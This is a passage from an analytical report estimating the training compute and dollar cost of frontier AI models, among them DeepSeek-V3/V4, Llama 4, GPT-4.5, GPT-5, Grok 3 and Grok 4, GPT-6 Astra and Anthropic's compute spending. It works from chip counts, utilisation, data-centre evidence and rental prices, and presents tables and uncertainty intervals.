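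| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from the formula | Chip-hours | Rental cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million (disclosed) | $5.6 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 million (disclosed) | $10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.38 million (disclosed) | $4.8 million |
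| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million (inferred) | $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million (inferred) | $16 million |

A model's total number of parameters does not determine its active number. The Decoder gives totals for two other large Chinese open-weight models, 1.1 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 754 billion for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Among the models in the table, the total is between 6 and 33 times the active number, so a total alone leaves a fivefold uncertainty in the active number, and the number of training tokens would also have to be estimated.

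The Llama 4 costs also leave out a teacher model, and a much bigger one. Meta trained a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, to teach Scout and Maverick, and was still training it when it released them. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times as much as Scout and Maverick together. If its training achieved the same FLOP per chip-hour as theirs, it would cost $110 million to $130 million, around twice the rental estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. The disclosed chip-hours for Llama 4 come to $15 million, which leaves out most of the spending.

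### The blind spot for reinforcement learning

The formula and the count of 33 trillion tokens both leave out the work done after pretraining, which was extensive for V4. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first by fine-tuning on examples and then with reinforcement learning. A single model then learned from all the specialists.

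Adding the missing FLOP would still leave the estimate too low, because reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. At 5 percent utilisation, compared with 35 percent for pretraining, a stage that adds 10 percent to the computation adds 70 percent to the cost.

Gaps like these also affect later comparisons. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, plots models by training computation, estimated with the same formula. It excludes reinforcement learning from its own model's total, and it has to assume that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure reported for the previous generation.

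### What they can tell us about closed models

The open-weight reports are most useful for converting FLOP into dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining cost about $1.6 million for both V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, $2.1 million for Maverick and $2.5 million for Scout. These runs differed in design, number format and developer, yet the highest cost is only about 1.5 times the lowest. A closed developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP on similar chips at a similar price would therefore have spent roughly $160 million to $250 million on pretraining. The rate would need adjusting for newer chips, and it would be far too low for reinforcement learning.

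It also needs a FLOP total, which the open-weight reports can't supply for other developers' models. Even V4-Pro's pretraining used only a quarter of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, so its size is weak evidence of what a richer company would attempt. Inferring the total from performance is risky too. Epoch AI's test-score method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. An efficient model scores like one trained with more computation, and outsiders don't know how efficient the closed developers are.

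## The cost of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, in February 2025. It did not publish the model's size, the computation used to train it or the chip-hours used. The clearest public evidence of the model's size was its price. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers because it cost so much to run. Price is poor evidence of training cost, though, because the cost of answering a question depends mostly on the number of active parameters, while the cost of training depends equally on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

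Outsiders have therefore estimated the cost from the number of chips OpenAI probably used and the time it probably used them for.

### Multiplying three guesses

For most models, Epoch AI estimates the training FLOP first and then converts the total into dollars. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the computation, so it multiplied the number of chips, the number of days and an hourly price, which avoided having to guess the utilisation.

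Epoch AI gave each input a low value (the 10th percentile) and a high value (the 90th percentile). For example, it estimated a 10% chance that the number of chips was below 40,000 and a 10% chance that it was above 100,000. The middle column below shows the geometric mean of the low and high values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
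| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Rental cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The range of days comes from Epoch AI's view that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. A run from the end of May to the start of September takes about 93 days, and one from the start of May to the end of September takes 153.

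The outer columns differ by a factor of nine, but they are much less likely than the individual inputs that produce them. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or below their low values is one in a thousand. The chance that the cost is below $130 million is somewhat higher, because other combinations, such as a very small cluster and an average price, could also bring it that low.

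To find it, the inputs need probability distributions. Denain and Wu, who use the same price range, treat the price as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The same treatment works for the chips and the days:

1. The high value is 1.58 times the middle value for chips, 1.35 times for days and 1.41 times for the price. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.46, 0.30 and 0.35.
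2. Adding the logarithms would give the extreme case in the table, where everything goes wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add instead: √(0.46² + 0.30² + 0.35²) = 0.65.
3. Converting back from logarithms, e^0.65 is 1.9. The 80 percent interval therefore runs from $390 million divided by 1.9 to $390 million multiplied by 1.9.

That is about **$205 million to $750 million**. A 90 percent interval would be $170 million to $900 million. There is a 1 to 2 percent chance that the cost was below $130 million, and the same chance that it was above $1.19 billion.

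Treating the inputs as independent probably makes these intervals slightly too wide, because a larger cluster would have finished the same job in fewer days, and a customer renting 100,000 chips could probably negotiate a lower price than one renting 40,000. The more serious risk is that one of the input ranges is in the wrong place, since multiplying the ranges can't correct that error.

Epoch AI's other figures imply nearly the same central estimate for GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu put the final runs of all the models OpenAI released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025 at about $500 million. Epoch AI's ranges for the other models include 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and a wide 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. At the geometric midpoint of each range, with 30 percent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour, the runs other than GPT-4.5 would have cost about $75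 million in total, which leaves a little over $400 million for GPT-4.5. This checks only the arithmetic, because the $500 million total already includes Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

The $200 million figure that also circulates is a round number from an example in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In a footnote there, Epoch AI expects the real cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

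### The buildings in Arizona

The number of chips has the widest range of the three inputs. Epoch AI based that range on a third-party estimate and on its own analysis of satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the general procedure, which combines such images with building permits and company statements. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power its machines can draw. Dividing that by the power per chip gives a chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Goodyear's first building can draw 40 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment.

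That building opened in April 2023, according to *Microsoft Goodyear*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory last updated in July 2026. The second building opened in January 2025 and doubled the site to 58,000 H100-equivalents. On this timeline, the site had only 29,000 in the summer of 2024, well below the low input of 40,000. With 29,000 chips and the middle values for days and price, the cost falls to $180 million.

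SemiAnalysis dates the second building earlier. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) describes one building of H100s completed in 2023 and a separate one with H200s, a later version of the chip, in 2024. If the second was running by May of that year, OpenAI could have used 58,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimated cost returns to $360 million. The date one building opened therefore changes the estimated cost of the model by a factor of two. Epoch AI interpolated its date from satellite images, so it could be wrong, but it would have to be about eight months too late for the building to have been available for the whole run.

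The high input of 100,000 chips is harder to support from the Goodyear site alone. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 chips that year, and that Microsoft's largest was in Arizona. But on Epoch AI's timeline, Goodyear did not pass 58,000 H100-equivalents until September 2025. A 100,000-chip run in 2024 would have needed machines elsewhere, which is possible because the same article reported that OpenAI was already carrying out plans to spread training over several sites.

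Satellite images also can't show who was using the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of Goodyear, and in May 2026 Microsoft indicated that it had trained its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, there.

### Does the computation fit?

At 30 percent utilisation, 185 million H100-hours give about 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 9 or 10 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT, so half a version would suggest a tenfold increase. This is weak support for the estimate, however, because a version number is a marketing decision.

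Epoch AI's list of very large models gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about three times the figure for GPT-4. Epoch labels this estimate "low-precision" and appears to have inferred it from test scores. At 30 percent utilisation and $2.12 an hour, a run of that size would cost $127 million. If OpenAI had instead used 185 million chip-hours, the chips would have averaged 10 percent of their peak speed, compared with 35 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

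The test-score method is a bad fit for GPT-4.5 because it underestimates the size of large runs with disappointing results, and GPT-4.5's results were disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Still, the low figures for computation and chip count are compatible, since 29,000 chips would need only 21 percent utilisation to perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the usual range. The 80 percent interval above implies about a 6 percent chance that the run cost $180 million or less, which seems too low given the newer timeline for Goodyear. The central estimate of $390 million is still reasonable if the second building opened in early 2024 or OpenAI used a second site. The evidence now supports costs in the lower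 half of the interval much more strongly than costs in the upper half.

These are all rental costs. At the $1.49 per H100-hour calculated for Llama, the amortised cost of 185 million chip-hours would be about $275 million, or slightly less because the chips were a few months older. Microsoft paid the capital cost of Goodyear's first two buildings, which Epoch AI puts at $3.1 billion.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

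OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier version had used more training computation than its predecessor, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more than GPT-5. Neither model's exact total is known, and Epoch AI's argument is based mostly on OpenAI's incentives.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much computation on pretraining as on all later training. Around September of that year, they found ways to use far more reinforcement learning productively, by training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling the computation for later training now improved models at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and cost much less because later training had started so small. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In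 its example, the pretraining cost of a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million.

The $22 million total is the cost of matching GPT-4.5 in an example with round numbers. It is not an estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI wanted to be better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also warns that the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies with the test.

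The new methods let OpenAI train a better model with less computation, but it could have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself instead of choosing a smaller base model (the pretrained network on which the later training builds). *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported at the launch that OpenAI had hinted at using GPT-4.5 as the basis for a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-4.5 this way would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and OpenAI would have had to repeat many of its experiments at that size. It also needed more suitable training problems than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

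The supply of chips was another limit. You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. By his figures, a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would have taken around 800,000 H100s running for months. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about half that increase, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He called that "pretty irresponsible". The chip supply therefore rules out a GPT-5 with the traditional hundredfold increase, but not one somewhat larger than GPT-4.5, so explaining why OpenAI didn't train one that size depends more on the argument about time and experiments.

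A smaller base model is also cheaper to run, which must have appealed to OpenAI given GPT-4.5's prices. Epoch AI is unsure how much the lower running cost mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

### Less computation is not always less money

Epoch AI's conclusion is about FLOP, and the conclusion about dollars is less certain, because reinforcement learning gets less out of each chip-hour. Suppose GPT-5 used half as much computation as GPT-4.5, split evenly between pretraining at 30 percent utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10 percent. Each operation in the second half would cost three times as much as one in the first. The run would then cost

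**0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.0**

times as much as GPT-4.5, assuming that nearly all of GPT-4.5's computation was pretraining at 30 percent and that the hourly price was the same. With a quarter of GPT-4.5's computation and the same split, it would cost half as much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the split, so "probably cheaper than GPT-4.5" is about as much as the evidence supports.

If OpenAI used a larger model to write training examples for GPT-5, some of the larger model's cost arguably counts toward GPT-5's. Epoch AI raises this possibility but does not settle how to count that cost.

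GPT-5 almost certainly cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it took more computation once experiments are counted, since OpenAI's yearly spending on computation for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Figures for the "cost of GPT-5" can be much larger when they include this wider spending. For instance, an Epoch AI study of whether AI companies can make a profit compared what GPT-5 earned in its four months as OpenAI's main model with all of the company's research and development costs in the four months before launch. At $9 billion a year, four months of computation alone costs $3 billion.

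### Release order and the cost trend

GPT-4's final training run ended in August 2022 and cost about $78 million at rental prices. If GPT-4.5's run cost $390 million and ended in September 2024, the cost of OpenAI's largest run grew by a factor of 5 in 25 months, or 2.2 per year. If it cost $180 million, the factor was 1.5 per year. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 instead could show even slower growth, and comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 would probably make training costs appear to be falling.

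Neither comparison would describe the industry. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Before 2024, the best model was often also the most expensive, so a list of flagship releases was a fair substitute for a list of the largest runs.

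Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. On one estimate, developers could increase the computation for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining, it matches pretraining after two such increases, and further growth then raises the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5.

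A cost trend for the largest runs has to use the most expensive run completed in each period, regardless of the model's name or test scores. GPT-4.5 therefore belongs to 2024, the year before Cotra's projection reaches $1 billion, even though OpenAI released it in 2025. GPT-5 cannot be the 2025 entry if it cost less than Grok 4.

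## The cost of Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 4's training run is the most expensive with a detailed public estimate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), released the model in July 2025, five months after Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times its estimate for GPT-4.

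xAI published none of these numbers. They all go back to the Grok 3 run and to the company's statements about how much further it scaled up Grok 4, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

### Grok 2 and Grok 3

xAI described each model's training as a multiple of the one before, so the estimates start with Grok 2, from August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI trained it on about 15,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the available hardware, the training time and company statements. At the 35 percent utilisation that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, that takes 24 million H100-hours, or 67 days on 15,000 chips. At $2 an hour it costs about $48 million, which falls between the two published estimates of $30 million (amortised) and $107 million (rental).

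For Grok 3, xAI built Colossus, a much larger cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, which came into use around September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. In January 2025 Musk announced that pretraining was complete, "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Ten times Grok 2's total is 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster could have done that much computation, since 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

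Epoch AI gives a higher figure, 4.6 × 10²⁶, and labels it "high-precision". Some of the difference may come from Musk's looser remark, reported by R&D World, that Colossus was closer to 15 times as powerful as xAI's previous cluster than the supposed ten. Fifteen times Grok 2's total is 4.5 × 10²⁶.

R&D World also gives about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, which would have occupied 100,000 chips for 83 days and fits between September and January. At that many GPU-hours, a total of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 42 percent utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ implies 65 percent. The lower total is more plausible unless xAI used 8-bit numbers, because 42 percent is close to what Meta achieved while its chips were running and 65 percent is above the usual range.

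At $2 an hour, 200 million GPU-hours cost $400 million. Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which give a range of $300 million to $600 million. On either compute figure, Grok 3 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it was the first model that Epoch AI identified above that level. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 earlier, so GPT-4.5 would have been first if the estimate based on its chips is right.

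### How much larger was Grok 4?

At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. R&D World quotes him as saying, "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2".

The hundredfold increase over Grok 2 can't refer to total computation, which would have come to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips by then, but even with all of them running at 40 percent utilisation, the job would have taken about 440 days, or 220 with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. Both are longer than the roughly six months between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and the release of Grok 4.

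The second tenfold increase makes more sense as a claim about reinforcement learning alone. The Information reported that xAI used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes using the 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the computation used previously.

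If Grok 3's reinforcement learning was about a tenth the size of its pretraining, a tenfold increase would have made the two stages equal and Grok 4's total roughly double Grok 3's.

Grok 4 may also have started from the same pretrained network as Grok 3. xAI has never confirmed this, but it charged the same prices for both models, so they are probably at least similar in size. If the models do share a network, the two cost estimates overlap because both include the same pretraining, and adding $400 million to $490 million would count most of that money twice.

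### Checking the $490 million

A cost of $490 million for 246 million chip-hours works out to $1.99 per chip-hour, within the range of $1.90 to $2.20 that Epoch AI assumed. That range implies a total of $467 million to $541 million, but it reflects only uncertainty about rental prices. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the total would be $370 million to $740 million.

Epoch AI also calculated the cost from the hardware's loss of value plus electricity, and got $490 million again. The close match is surprising, because the rental estimate for GPT-4 was twice the amortised one. H100 rents had fallen a long way by 2025, which could be one reason, but the match also depends on what xAI paid for its chips.

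1. Epoch AI assumed 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the middle of that range, 310 gigawatt-hours cost about $39 million.
2. That leaves $451 million for the hardware, or $1.83 per chip-hour.
3. An H100 that cost $55,400 with its server and network, the price used for Llama, would lose $2.04 an hour when new. The total would be about $540 million.
4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts Colossus's hardware at $7 billion, which is $35,000 a chip. A new chip at that price loses $1.29 an hour, and the total falls to about $360 million.

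Both methods start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement says nothing about whether xAI used that many.

The energy estimate has the same weakness. An H100 in Colossus can draw 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by the usual three-quarters for actual draw:

**0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 1.28 kilowatts per chip**

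Over 246 million chip-hours, that comes to 315 gigawatt-hours, which matches the published 310 after rounding. The peak before the last step is 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or 340 megawatts for 200,000 chips. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives Colossus's power as 280 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Using that figure would lower the electricity to about 260 gigawatt-hours and the cost by about $7 million, which is small compared with the $490 million estimate.

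### A utilisation of 57 percent

The FLOP total is harder to reconcile with the chip-hours:

**5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (246 million hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 57 percent**

This is near the top of the usual range and would be excellent for pretraining alone. It is very hard to believe for a run with a large share of reinforcement learning, since Denain and Wu assume at most 20 percent for that stage.

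Lower-precision arithmetic could explain it. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the same FLOP and hours would give a utilisation of 28 or 29 percent. DeepSeek had already trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, so the technique was available. But xAI didn't mention number formats in its announcement.

xAI claims in the announcement that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times more compute-efficient. This could mean that each chip performed more operations per hour, or that the model learned more from each operation while utilisation stayed unchanged.

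It seems more likely that the two numbers come from separate calculations. The Grok 3 figures have the same problem, since they imply a utilisation of 65 percent. If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a total of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 leaves only 0.4 × 10²⁶ for the additional reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. "Pretraining scale" suggests much more than that, at least if the scale is in FLOP.

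### Equal FLOP or equal time?

xAI may have been comparing chip time instead. A company that plans its work around a fixed number of machines has good reason to count in chip-hours, and an hour of reinforcement learning produces far fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own attempts one token at a time, and these can run to tens of thousands of tokens. For each new token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, and they spend much of the time waiting for them. (Some of the 200,000 chips that SemiAnalysis counts in Colossus were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more and faster memory. They would have reduced the waiting somewhat.)

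The prices for using Grok 4 allow a rough comparison of how efficiently pretraining and reinforcement learning use chips. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, although both take about the same number of FLOP per token. Processing input resembles pretraining, and generating output resembles reinforcement learning. If the prices are proportional to chip time, reinforcement learning gets about a fifth as many FLOP from each chip-hour as pretraining does.

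With equal chip time and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, the total is then

**3 × 10²⁶ + (3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5) = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

Prices also include profit and reflect what customers will pay, so the factor of five is only a guess, though it falls within the range implied by researchers' assumptions about utilisation. The middle values in the main text of Denain and Wu imply that pretraining gets 2.3 times as many FLOP per hour as reinforcement learning, which would make the total 4.3 × 10²⁶. Those in their appendix imply 7 times as many, which would make it 3.4 × 10²⁶. Both totals are below 5 × 10²⁶, and well below the 6 × 10²⁶ that would result if pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal FLOP.

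### What the dispute does to the cost

If xAI used 246 million chip-hours, the cost was $490 million whichever estimate of the total computation is correct. Each 10²⁴ FLOP cost $1.0 million if the total was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $1.4 million if it was 3.6 × 10²⁶, a difference that matters for any comparison of price-performance with GPT-4.

The number of chip-hours is less certain. The estimate for Grok 4 is only 23 percent higher than the 200 million hours for Grok 3. If Grok 4's pretraining took as many hours as Grok 3's, that leaves 46 million hours for reinforcement learning, worth about $92 million. But xAI says it used as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which would bring the total closer to 400 million hours.

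| Assumption about Grok 4 | Chip-hours | FLOP | Rental cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Epoch AI | 246 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |
| Both stages equal in chip time | 400 million | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | $800 million |
| Both stages equal in FLOP | 660 million | 6 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion |

(The last two rows assume that pretraining took 200 million hours and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second row uses the factor of five and the third uses 2.3.)

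The third row is the least likely. Reinforcement learning would have needed all 200,000 chips for 96 days, which was possible but would have left few chips for anything else. With the factor of five, it would have needed them for 208 days, longer than the time between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and the release of Grok 4.

The second row deserves more weight, because xAI could have done 200 million hours of reinforcement learning in six weeks on the full cluster. Both inputs are uncertain, though. The 200 million hours for Grok 3 are a press figure without a published method, and xAI was advertising the size of its training when it made the comparison with pretraining. Musk's hundredfold claim shows how exaggerated such statements can be. $490 million remains a reasonable central estimate, but the true cost is more likely to be several hundred million dollars above it than several hundred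 million below.

### The price of Colossus

The hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, 14 times the central estimate for Grok 4's training run. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-4 and for Llama 3.1 405B. Grok 3 used about half as many chips, so at the same price per chip its hardware cost about $3.5 billion, nine times the rental estimate for the run.

xAI bought these machines itself, whereas OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres. Even if Grok 4 took 400 million chip-hours, that is less than three months' work for 200,000 chips.

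*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) puts the whole Memphis campus at 1.29 gigawatts, 670,000 chips and $48.7 billion of capital. That capital figure is a hundred times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, but most of the hardware arrived after the run ended and should not be counted in an estimate of what Grok 4 required.

### Is it still the largest?

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* supports this indirectly. It tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million, which puts the record at about $400 million, close to the Grok 4 estimate after allowing for inflation and rounding. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from the autumn of 2026 gives no cost for a larger run.

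Grok 4 is still the largest run with a published estimate, though it may not be the largest overall. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for leading language models, someone would have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the summer of 2026. A year without a new record could mean that growth has slowed or that developers no longer disclose enough for anyone to make an estimate.

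There is no published estimate above Grok 4's for Grok 5 or any later 4.x model, and the public information is mostly about hardware. Musk said that xAI's second Memphis cluster, Colossus 2, had about 550,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in September 2026 and would have 1.21 million by the end of the year, according to Hardwareluxx's *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende*.

Running 550,000 chips for 90 days would use 1.2 billion chip-hours, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4, and on faster chips. xAI therefore has enough computing power for a training run costing several billion dollars. Whether it has done one depends on how it divides the cluster between training, experiments and customers, which can't be determined from the number of chips.

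## The closed models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without disclosing its training cost or total FLOP, and Anthropic has disclosed neither figure for Claude Mythos. Other disclosures by the two companies limit how much such runs could have cost. OpenAI said approximately how many GPUs trained Astra, and Anthropic opened its accounts to investors before its planned stock-market listing. Google and Meta also publish accounts, but these combine AI development with advertising, cloud services and other activities, so a budget estimate for Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse models would have no firm basis.

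### More than 100,000 GPUs in Texas

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run above that number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. (If so, GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000 GPUs, the top of Epoch AI's range for that cluster.) Asked whether Astra had a newly pretrained network, Brockman said OpenAI wasn't discussing internal details, so outsiders can't tell whether the run included pretraining.

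Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were Grace Blackwells, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) gives 100,000 GPUs in its headline but 100,000 racks in its text. The headline must be right, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, each faster than an H100, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's entire capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

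A rental estimate also depends on the length of the run and an hourly price, and OpenAI has disclosed neither. The table has the same layout as the GPT-4.5 estimate, with the geometric mean of the low and high values in the middle.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 122,000 | 150,000 |
| Days | 60 | 104 | 180 |
| Chip-hours | 144 million | 305 million | 648 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.50 | $3.54 | $5.00 |
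| Rental cost | $360 million | $1.1 billion | $3.2 billion |

Only the 100,000 in the first row comes from OpenAI. The upper figure of 150,000 assumes that OpenAI would have advertised a rounder, more impressive number if it had used many more GPUs. The number of days is based on the usual two to four months, with an allowance for a longer reinforcement learning stage. The lowest price is slightly above the $2.35 an hour that an H100 cost on a one-year contract in March 2026. The highest is about double that, because a Blackwell has roughly 2.5 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed.

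If each range is an 80 percent interval and the errors are independent, the method used for GPT-4.5 gives **$550 million to $2.1 billion**. The length of the run accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty (measured as variance of the logarithm), so knowing the start and end dates would narrow the range more than a better price estimate would. As with Llama 3.1 405B, the headline GPU count may also be a maximum that OpenAI reached for only part of the run.

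The claim that this was OpenAI's largest run adds little to the estimate. If it means that Astra used more FLOP than GPT-4.5, it only rules out costs below roughly $260 million, and the table's low case is already higher. The $260 million is what GPT-4.5's computation would cost on Blackwells, which do the same work for about a third less money than H100s did, using the middle price for each run.

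The number of GPUs also does not show whether Astra's run was larger than Grok 4's, because total compute depends on utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, 305 million Blackwell-hours yield about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's estimated total of 5 × 10²⁶. At 10 percent, which is more typical of reinforcement learning, they yield a little under 3 × 10²⁶.

The machines cost several times as much as the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Assuming each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment and the cooling, 100,000 to 150,000 GPUs need 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would cost $7.6 billion to $11.4 billion at that rate. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. A run on all of them would cost about $3.5 billion at the table's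 middle length and price.

### Working down from Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has not said how many chips trained Mythos or the Opus 5 models, but it has disclosed its total spending on computation. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. The costs include cloud fees, rented data centre space, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so they combine the rental and ownership costs that earlier estimates kept apart.

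Getting from that total to final training runs takes two shares:

**final runs = yearly spending on computation × research share × final-run share of research**

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computation in the first half of the year, of which at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. Free access to Claude cost at most the remaining $640 million, so the $5.93 billion is a minimum. Training and research alone took less than the combined total, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much its employees' use of Claude cost.

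Other evidence gives similar research shares. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 were $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for serving models, a research share of 74 percent. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving models, a research share of 60 percent.

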